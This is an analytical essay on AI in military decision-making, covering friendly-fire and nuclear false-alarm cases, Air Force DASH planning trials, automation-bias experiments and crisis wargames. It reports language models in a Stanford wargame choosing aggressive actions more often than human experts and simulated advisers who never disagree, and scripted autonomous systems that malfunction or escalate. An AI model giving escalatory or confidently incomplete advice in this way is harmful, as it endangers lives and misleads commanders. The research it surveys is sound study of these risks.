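Identification equipment failed again early on December 22, 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 jets in the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after US strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, and the cruiser's crew mistook them for Houthi missiles. The cruiser's first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

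TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists repeated failures of the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft and of Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. A landing helicopter had also forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shooting. The Navy later found the identification problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The sailors on duty did not know about the identification fault because, The Washington Times (2025) reported, they had taken over while the jets were returning and nobody had told them. They therefore did not recognise a jet as friendly when it gave no friendly signal.

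Training was poor as well. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defense it was directing, and its officers had no part in planning that day's strikes. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that one official in the group told investigators their joint training at sea had lasted just two days. Some of the cruiser's crew believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

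The evidence on fatigue is weaker. The shooting happened in the middle of the night, after the Houthis responded earlier than the crew had expected, and TWZ describes the added stress. But none of the three sources, TWZ, Seck and The Washington Times, reports a finding that fatigue was a cause, and the Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions.

Investigators still found the captain's decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", because several pieces of evidence showed that the jets were friendly. For almost five minutes after the first report of the shooting, the carrier group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire, even though someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

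Simple automation could have alerted every new shift that the identification equipment was broken. More human checking would also have helped, but only if the people doing it had practiced together and knew which instruments to doubt.

### Nuclear false alarms, 1979 to 1983

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. On June 3, 1980, and again three days later, a faulty computer chip made American warning screens show incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Each time, officers checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no sign of an attack. The military still took precautions before it was certain, launching fighters in 1979 and having bomber crews start their engines in 1980.

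On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely detected a handful of American missiles, apparently because sunlight reflecting off clouds had disrupted its sensors. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as a false alarm. Kania explains that he expected a real American strike to be a massive salvo, and she thinks an officer who trusted the system could have set off a nuclear war. That may overstate the danger, because other people would still have had to decide to launch.

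Petrov's reasoning would have failed at NORAD in 1979, because the simulated attack was as large as a real one might be. The American officers did not have to rely on a good guess, because they could check independent sensors. All of these alarms support human checking, but the American ones offer a better model for it, since a military can build a second sensor more reliably than it can find another officer with Petrov's judgment.

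### Where AI might have helped or hurt

None of the systems in these cases was a modern language model, so the entries below are judgments about what newer software could have done.

| Case | What AI might have corrected | What AI might have worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | It could have found the embassy's new address in the phone book or a 1997 intelligence report | It could have presented the guessed location with more confidence |
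| Hainan | It could have warned Wang that he was too close | It could have read the destroyers' movement as preparation for an attack |
| Vincennes | It could have flagged that the reported descent contradicted the radar | It could have combined the F-14 code and recent threat warnings into a high threat score |
| Patriot | It could have told aircraft from missiles more accurately | It could have made operators even less willing to intervene |
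| Gettysburg | It could have noticed that the "missiles" were flying like jets about to land | It could have counted the missing friendly signal as evidence of an enemy |
| NORAD | It could have recognized data from a known exercise | It could have rated the attack as real, having learned from exercises what an attack looks like |
| Petrov | It could have compared the alarm with the weather and the position of the sun | It could have replaced the officer who doubted the alarm |

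Several of these corrections need only a current database, a working receiver or a clearer screen. Language models would add a new problem, because their summaries leave things out. The Vincennes crew had one stray F-14 code, a steady climb on the radar, an airliner running 27 minutes late and an officer's suggestion that the aircraft was a commercial flight. If software had reduced this evidence to "probable F-14, closing", Rogers would have had no reason to look further in the last minute before he fired. He might have held his fire if the summary had put the climb and the officer's suggestion first.

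## Controlled tests of people with and without AI

Controlled tests can measure error rates, which accident reports lack. Participants work on similar problems with and without AI, and the organizers decide in advance what counts as a good answer. Military trials have mostly measured speed, while university researchers have studied when people follow bad advice.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

The best-known military trials are the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), three of which ran in 2025. In each, programmers work for about two weeks with battle managers, who direct aircraft in a fight. The programmers write small tools for one step of the battle managers' job, and the Air Force compares results with and without the tools in a simulated battle.

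| Trial | Task | People alone | AI tools or people using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide what could and should be done about each object | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid answers |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | Draft complete courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

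In the first trial, American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. Henley (2025), writing for an Air Force public affairs office, reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the software's errors were "on par with human error". Because the aided round always came second, practice may explain some of the improvement. If "on par" refers to the error rate, the tools produced about three times as many wrong answers along with three times as many valid ones.

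The difference in speed was largest in the second trial, where the software produced roughly 400 plans for every one from the staff. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who gave those figures, as adding that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that might use a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such an omission may be harder to spot than a hallucination, because every statement in the plan could be true.

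The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favorable. It reports that the software was as accurate as people, and that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude's remark doesn't contradict this, because the human plans may have had just as many flaws. But someone still has to find the flaws, and an officer who spends two minutes checking each of ten plans needs 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is more than an officer would read.

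DASH 3 produced the strongest result for AI, and Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, presents it as an improvement in speed and quality. About half of the human plans were unworkable, which would be a serious problem for the Air Force if that were normal for trained battle managers. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, explained the low score in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people tended to forget under pressure but the best software retained in full.

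The 97% figure also comes from the best of several tools. Its developer had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so that the software could read them, which a headquarters might not have time to do in a real crisis. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays manually. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, but he said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from.

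The Air Force graded the plans itself. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of people or plans, or the standard for calling a plan viable. The figures are therefore good evidence that software can draft plans much faster than people, but weaker evidence that its plans are twice as good.

Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan. If software did all 13, each step came out right 97% of the time, the errors were independent, and nobody corrected them, only about 67% of plans would be free of error (0.97^13). The Air Force began to link steps in May 2026 by connecting different companies' tools for identifying objects, matching weapons or other capabilities to them, and drafting plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed nearly an hour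 for one tasking and could do five or six in that time with the software. Ohlund said the early results showed faster decisions, but his team was still analyzing the data.

### What an Army brigade chose not to use

Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI in a large field exercise in Louisiana in April 2026. His staff gave language models military doctrine to work from and set up separate chatbots for each section. Bell decided not to use them for courses of action. Language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", he said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026).

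*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, an article from the US Army War College, describes a similar weakness in a planning tool called Donovan. When asked how long a unit would take to move, Donovan produced a guess from its database instead of calculating the time. The Air Force's better results probably owe a lot to purpose-built tools, which used tables of weapons data that people had checked, so the two services were testing rather different kinds of AI.

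Bell did find the models useful for paperwork. His staff could send a warning order, the early notice that lets lower units start preparing, within half an hour of receiving instructions from division. The battalions finished their defensive plans 72 hours early and used the time to rehearse and lay extra obstacles. AI also processed more than 25,000 battlefield reports in ten days. These are a commander's impressions, since no similar brigade fought the same exercise without AI, and Bell did not say how many of the reports the software misread.

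### Twenty people or 2,000

The claim that 20 people using Maven matched a staff of 2,000 from the Iraq war rests on a less controlled comparison than either of these. For Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023.

The 20 people were working in exercises, some with live fire at practice targets, while the larger staff was fighting a war. Nobody gave both groups the same targets. Probasco uses efficiency as the measure but publishes no count of targets found, missed or wrongly chosen, because details of a system in use are sensitive. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the *time* needed for targeting, but the original comparison was of the number of people.

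Other sources give a smaller ratio. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps' work on Maven, said a staff could plan an operation the size of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which cites The Economist. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets American forces could strike in a day. A targeting cell is only part of a planning staff, so these figures can all be right.

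Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. With 20 people sharing the work, each has 72 seconds per decision, which may be enough to confirm that a target in the desert is a tank but not to find out whether an embassy has moved.

The available accuracy figures are old. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in York's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (2024). Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* reported that in exercises in late 2023, US Central Command found that an AI recommendation engine "frequently fell short" of people in choosing weapons and the order of attack. Two years later, the best tool in DASH 3 was beating people at a related task. The old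 scores are weak evidence about today's models, but the drop in snow shows that an average can hide a condition in which a system fails. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it. They could do this because they knew what the right answers looked like.

### A Chinese claim of 48 seconds

China has published much less. In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their system, which uses DeepSeek's language model, assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters reported on their summary but could not verify the claim.

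If planners assessed 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours, they spent about 17 seconds on each, too little for any staff to do it seriously. An earlier report, GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025), drew on the university's website and said instead that a commander takes 48 hours to arrange a scenario, while the AI generates 10,000 possibilities in 48 seconds. This account is more plausible, because a computer can quickly vary the terrain, weather and forces in a template. But generating a scenario is much easier than judging who would win it or how Washington would respond.

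Neither report gives a quality score or names an outside judge. The claim is decent evidence that Chinese researchers are using language models to build military simulations, but it doesn't show that any Chinese commander can plan 3,600 times faster. American officials who think it does may feel pressure to speed up their own planning.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Automation bias researchers study what people do with advice once they have it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

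In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. If the same is true in military headquarters, a short introductory course on AI could leave officers more inclined to defer to it than no course would.

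Changing an answer is not always a mistake, though. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser who has supposedly had extensive training, and they couldn't know that the advice was right only about half the time. Automation bias is therefore only part of the reliance that the 23% measures.

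Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. To isolate automation bias, they counted how often participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where they could check the aircraft against a guide. They conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the civilians.

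The cadets also switched less often than the civilians overall. A summary table in the paper lists the rates as 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The proportional gap is about the same in both.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Skill could also contribute, since the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians only 52%. But in the nine-country study, each extra correct practice round lowered the rate at which people switched their answers on AI advice by only about one percentage point, so skill probably explains little of the gap. Other differences are harder to rule out. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and they took it three years after the civilians, when far more people had used AI.

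Cadets are also not yet officers, and none of them was on night duty in a command post, responsible for protecting a carrier group. Evidence on serving personnel comes mostly from trials like DASH, whose published results do not include how often the operators caught a bad plan.

### Advice at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants looked at ambiguous images, decided whether they showed enemy combatants or civilians, and chose whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and participants trusted the most human-like virtual robot only modestly more than the least human-like one.

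The harm from deferring to a machine is easy to calculate when its advice is random. Suppose an officer makes 100 decisions, each between two options, and would get 80 right alone. A machine recommends one option at random each time, and the officer defers to it in half of their disagreements. The machine will disagree with 40 of the 80 correct judgments, and the officer will abandon 20 of them. It will also disagree with 10 of the 20 wrong judgments, and the officer will correct 5. Accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, even though the officer approved every decision.

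The reversal rate looks much higher than in the aircraft studies partly because those studies calculated it differently. Horowitz and Kahn's 23% includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, which should be about half of all rounds. If almost nobody switched when the adviser agreed with them, participants gave way in roughly 46% of disagreements. The same estimate for the cadets is 28%.

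People do not always defer to machines. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, found participants wary of a robot even when it agreed with them. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. But these were written comments, and people who distrust a machine in principle may still defer to it when they are unsure and short of time. The type of judgment also matters, because a person can believe that software identifies tanks better than they do without trusting it to decide whether to fire.

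Researchers call the opposite error algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better. The War Zone describes a Pentagon test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser Vincennes as another example because they say its combat system had correctly identified the airliner, but the official investigation does not support that claim.

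### How a better tool can lead to worse decisions

A team's accuracy depends on how much good advice its members accept and how much bad advice they reject. The invented example below has 100 radar contacts. Each is either friendly or hostile, so overruling a wrong label always gives the right one.

| The tool is right on | Good advice wrongly overruled | Bad advice caught | Final decisions that are right |
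|---|---|---|---|
| 80 contacts | 2 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 93 |
| 90 contacts | 0 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 91 |
| 90 contacts | 18 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 74 |

In the first row, officers know that the tool is mediocre, so they check it and catch most of its errors. The tool in the second row makes half as many errors, but the officers have come to trust it and catch only one, so the team does slightly worse. If they had checked the second tool as carefully as the first, they would have got about 95 right.

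The officers in the last row have heard that they should keep control, so they overrule the tool a fifth of the time. Because they can't tell its good advice from its bad, most of the advice they reject is good. They would have done much better to accept everything. A rule requiring officers to disagree with the tool sometimes would produce the same result, unless they had an independent way of knowing when it was wrong.

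A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, is evidence for the change between the first two rows. It found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. When errors are rare, people get little practice at catching them. This could matter more as AI improves, because an officer who has seen 500 correct assessments in a row is badly prepared to catch an error in the next one.

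*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments and provides the broadest evidence on teams of people and AI. On average, these teams did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, usually considered small (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). Adding the AI improved the result when people were better at the task, but adding people made it worse when the AI was better. The paper also reports losses in tasks that involved making a decision and significantly greater gains in tasks that involved creating something.

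Militaries ask AI to help with both kinds of task. Drafting an order or a course of action is creation, and the favorable accounts from Nguyen and Bell's brigade fit that pattern. Deciding whether a contact is hostile is a choice between given options, the kind of task where the experiments found losses. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the current language models, so the size of the effect may have changed. The pattern is less reassuring now because AI outperforms people at many more tasks.

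A higher score for the software is not enough reason for a headquarters to remove the person. The experiments generally treat errors as equal, whereas wrongly attacking a Chinese command post is far worse than wrongly leaving it alone. A human check that lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if it stops the few errors that could start a war, but an average score does not show whether it does.

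People may also lose accuracy by averaging their own estimates with a machine's, a habit suggested by the title of *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. If an analyst thinks a fleet needs ten days to load and a model estimates four, the analyst may settle on seven. That is sensible if the two are equally reliable and make unrelated mistakes. But if the model is much better, the average still contains half of the analyst's error, and if someone has fed the model false data, it contains half of the error that data caused.

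### Training, confidence labels and checking

The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and showed less automation bias, which is encouraging for training. But cadets also differ from civilians in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether a course on AI reduced their bias. A proper test would give the course to a randomly chosen half of a class and compare the two halves afterwards.

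The same experiment offers a limited test of confidence labels. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The young civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Officers should pay attention to testing, but the researchers in this experiment assigned the label at random, so it carried no information about whether the advice was right. The cadets had no way to check the label they believed, and an officer who sees "missile launcher, 0.87" on a screen is in much the same position.

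Simplistic or very demanding explanations can also increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. The most effective designs get users to examine the output critically and verify it independently. For a target, that might mean showing the original photograph before the label, or asking the officer to record a judgment first. A recorded judgment isn't enough without other information to examine, since the participants in the aircraft and robot experiments all wrote down a first answer before they changed their minds.

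Feedback is another way to learn when to trust a machine. In one experiment in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, people judged whether items from a production line were faulty, received a machine's opinion, made a final decision and then learned the correct answer. After enough rounds, they could compare the machine's record with their own. Officers could learn this way in exercises, particularly if the organizers planted convincing errors, but not for judgments about Beijing's intentions.

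Each of these remedies takes time. Claude's answer to the flawed plans in DASH 2 was to have a person confirm that they were viable, but the Air Force's headline figures cover only the time the software took to produce its plans. A fairer measure would include the time a competent officer needed to check a plan and be ready to sign it. The AI would probably still be faster, but by much less than 400 to one.

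### Tests without an opponent

No trial or experiment described here measured escalation, which would have been difficult to include because organizers need a correct answer to score against. They can decide whether an aircraft is friendly or whether a weapon will work against a target in cloud, but they don't know how Xi Jinping would react to the loss of a radar station.

A plan can therefore pass every test and still be dangerous. Suppose one course of action destroys a command post that also serves China's nuclear forces, and another jams a radar for six hours. If both would work with the available aircraft and fuel, a grader checking for tactical validity will pass both. A tool that produces 30 times as many valid options may well produce 30 times as many like the first. Similarly, participants in the aircraft experiments finish the task once they correctly label a plane "enemy," but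 a ship's captain would still have to decide whether the plane was attacking or only watching.

These trials also do not settle how commanders will use the time they save, which matters for the argument that AI could make a crisis safer. Bell's staff used it to wargame their plan, while his battalions rehearsed. Ohlund welcomed the chance to "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". Both uses are reasonable once a battle has begun. In a crisis, wargaming and rehearsal would give officers a chance to notice a mistake, while running several kill chains at once would give the other side more to react to.

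In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes a later Air Force experiment that drew on game theory and gave participants ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The organizers also changed the rules of engagement as the scenario unfolded. These conditions are closer to a real crisis, but the published account contains no results for speed or quality. Bell's brigade did face a thinking opponent in Louisiana, which launched three simulated chemical attacks and sent robots to breach the brigade's defenses. But both sides were there to fight, so neither had to decide whether to go to war.

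## Wargames with human players

In a wargame, people respond to an invented crisis and the organizers record their decisions. Wargames can be used to study escalation, unlike the Air Force's trials, because they don't require a known correct answer. The organizers assign roles, such as officials advising the US president, and brief the players on the available forces and what the other side has just done. The players then discuss and choose a response, often from a list. Sometimes a second team plays the opponent. In other games, the organizers write the opponent's moves in advance so that every team faces the same events.

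Some exercises are only meant to generate ideas. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), for example, had participants discuss four imaginary worlds with different levels of AI and human oversight in nuclear command. Such discussions can help people think of dangers they had missed. To learn what causes a decision, researchers have to run the same game with several teams and change one fact for some teams, chosen at random.

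### A lost drone and a lost crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran a wargame with 28 players who had military experience. They formed seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at an American air operations center with 30 minutes to work. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia, in a territorial dispute with a US ally, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

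All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, though two of them worried that retaliation could cause unwanted escalation. None of the drone teams recommended a strike. They preferred measures such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations, moving later flights away from the border, or sending fighters to escort them.

Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result was as lopsided as it could be. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams would have recommended strikes either way, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of giving all three the crewed aircraft. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation doesn't show how large the difference would be among presidents or Chinese generals. Lin-Greenberg also points to two real cases. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down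 a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Replacing crews with machines may still not make a crisis safer overall, because governments with less to lose may send more aircraft into danger. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg as saying that leaders are willing to use drones in disputes partly because drones are cheaper. Suppose, as an invented example, that losing a crew leads to a strike 60% of the time and losing a drone 10% of the time. Drones then cause fewer strikes only if opponents shoot them down less than six times as often as crewed aircraft. The Predator in the game also had a human pilot on the ground, so the players never had to respond to a decision made by software.

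### When a machine kills people

In a game led by researchers at Stanford University, the situation is reversed and the American machine does the killing. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran the game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams and reported the results in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). The experts played deputy cabinet officials and other senior advisers to the US president in 2026. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and had fired light weapons at one of its helicopters. The group's commander wanted to turn on an AI system that linked the defenses of all the ships and could fire without human approval. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

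The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time and others that it did so 95–99% of the time. They also varied how well the crew had trained with it. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on the decisions they tested. Players may have ignored the figures or wanted to limit the system's authority however accurate it was. The sample may also have been too small to detect a real effect. If the 48 teams were split evenly, a choice made by 12 of 24 teams in one group and 18 of 24 in the other would not be a statistically significant difference by the usual standard.

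In the second half of the game, the president has turned the system on regardless of the players' advice. Three days later, a destroyer connected to it fires on the militia boats, causing heavy Chinese casualties. Some teams then read intelligence that Xi Jinping considered the time ripe to take Taiwan, while others read that Beijing had called for calm and its boats had withdrawn. This difference affected the teams' choices. The experts were responding to evidence about China's intentions, and the case for AI looks weakest for that kind of judgment.

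*Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) mentioned "recent Stanford University war games" in September. These are probably later versions of the same game, run at Stanford's Hoover Institution by Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the study with Lamparth. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a 2026 Vox article, gives a player's account of one such session. This time the players, congressional-style staffers and China specialists in Washington, took the roles of senior Chinese officers advising Xi. Their AI system had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group insisted, even as the crisis worsened, that a human give the final order to fire. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans on a US ship.

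The organizers wrote both accidents into the script, so neither version shows how likely such a malfunction is or whether human approval would prevent it. The games are better evidence of how experts act before and after a malfunction. The Hoover players' refusal to give up the final order is some evidence against predictions that militaries will soon let machines decide. But they were sitting in a conference room, and a real crew under missile attack would have much less time to insist on giving that order themselves.

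### Autonomy as a signal

Players in an earlier game were more willing to hand over control. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a simulated conflict among the United States, China and their neighbors in which both people and machines made decisions. Players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

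Besides speed, RAND points to a change in deterrence. It has traditionally meant people trying to understand other people, but now a person may also have to interpret a machine's behavior, and a machine a person's. RAND expects machines to be worse at this, especially when the other side is trying to calm things down. For example, a Chinese captain might slow down to offer the Americans a way out, and targeting software might register only that the ship had become easier to hit.

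A government that signals this way takes a real risk, like Schelling's passenger rocking the boat, and it may deter nobody if its rival can't see which setting a system is on.

The Hoover game's results may differ from RAND's because its players were told to avoid escalation and asked directly whether a human should control the weapon, which probably encouraged caution. RAND's finding also comes from a single game without a comparison group. It shows that experts found this path to escalation plausible, but not how often it would occur or whether slower systems would have prevented it.

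RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and Lin-Greenberg found that losing a crew provoked more retaliation. These findings are compatible, since a rival has more reason to leave a crewed aircraft alone if attacking it is likely to bring a retaliatory strike. The likelihood of retaliation also makes a mistaken attack more dangerous. A government choosing between crewed and uncrewed systems therefore has to decide whether it is more worried about a deliberate attack or an accident.

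### Not knowing the rival's software

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, examined what happens when a government doesn't know how its rival uses AI. CSIS ran two exercises in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They represented Green, a nuclear power defending its ally Orange against Purple, another nuclear power. One randomly chosen group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that Purple had AI, not how Purple used it. Purple escalated in every round, whatever the players did.

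| Stage | What Purple did | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Put pressure on Orange in a maritime dispute | 10 responses at the mildest level, 14 at level 3 of 6 | 4 at the mildest level, 23 at level 3 |
| Round 2 | Fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange | Expected limited conventional retaliation if Green struck back | Expected the same |
| Round 3 | Attacked across the region, including Green's satellites and warning radars | Preferred limited strikes | Preferred larger conventional strikes |

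CSIS reported only one statistically significant difference, which was in the choice of military response in round 3. Players who knew less about Purple's AI wanted to "escalate to de-escalate", using a stronger blow to make up for what they didn't know. Those who knew more hoped that limited strikes would send a message to both Purple's leaders and its algorithms. The first-round figures show the same tendency, but each player chose three responses, so the totals come from only about 13 people per group.

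CSIS interprets the similar results in the early rounds as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. The design can't support such a broad conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. A fair test would include a group whose rival had no AI, which CSIS lists among the experiments still needed. With so few players, the exercises could also have missed fairly large differences. The exercises better support the narrower claim that uncertainty about a rival's software may lead officials to use more force once a war has started.

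The discussions also showed why knowing more about an opponent's AI does not remove the danger. Players who knew about Purple's AI considered attacking its decision-making systems to slow the crisis. In a war with China, that could look like an attempt to blind its leaders before a nuclear strike. Players who didn't know preferred to attack weapons. Some of them worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working from old data and giving even worse advice.

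Players in both groups wanted more surveillance, even though Purple might misread it. CSIS thinks warning software would be unlikely to mistake extra surveillance for the start of a war, because its training data would contain many surveillance flights and very few wars. That expectation is reasonable for software that estimates probabilities from past cases, but less reassuring if a military has deliberately set the software to be sensitive.

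### Language models in the same game

Lamparth and colleagues also ran the Stanford game with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI language models now several generations old. Each model simulated whole teams of six advisers, in 80 games for each version of the experiment. The table shows how many of the 21 possible actions each model chose about as often as people did, and how likely each kind of team was to act aggressively in the second half.

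| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by people | Aggressive after an aggressive first half | Aggressive after a cautious first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | n/a | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

GPT-3.5 matched the human players on more actions than GPT-4 or GPT-4o did. But that count weights firing on Chinese boats and gathering intelligence equally, and GPT-3.5 chose to fire 23 percentage points more often than either of the newer models. All three models were also more likely than people to choose "hold fire unless fired upon", so they were not simply more aggressive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than people to let the AI system choose targets while a human decided whether to fire.

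The percentages for aggression depend on what the researchers counted as aggressive. In the second half, they counted everything except diplomacy and economic incentives, even preserving the status quo, so the 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the cautious human teams wanted to fight. The researchers call their classification subjective and use it only to compare players with one another.

GPT-3.5 was 17 percentage points more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when its briefing included the president's priorities. Avoiding escalation was last on the list, after protecting American personnel and ships, and the model may have been following that order. A human adviser would probably understand that starting a war with China would endanger a carrier's crew, but commanders can't assume that a model will.

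The simulated advisers also hardly disagreed with each other, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to the team's choices. A commander who used one of these models to rehearse a debate would have heard much the same opinion from each adviser. The discussions were better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and the researchers expected later models to improve further.

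More cautious choices do not always produce a safer outcome, since an opponent may mistake restraint for weakness. Counting aggressive moves can't show this effect, and neither can the Stanford game, because the events of its second half do not depend on what a team chose in the first. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2023 game, adapted from a Stanford design, in which the opponent could react. A human team and an AI team each advised the United States, while institute staff played China and responded to each team separately, turn by turn. Researchers can therefore compare the results of each team's choices, although a single game can't separate the effect of those choices from the judgment of the people playing China.

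### What invented crises leave out

Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against using games that simulate combat to answer questions about deterrence and escalation. Military and political questions require different information, and designing a game that handles both rigorously is very hard. The Stanford, CSIS and Lin-Greenberg games partly avoid this problem by asking people for decisions instead of calculating battles. But they still rely on the organizers' idea of how an opponent behaves. In the CSIS game, for example, Purple always escalated, so players could not find out whether restraint would have worked.

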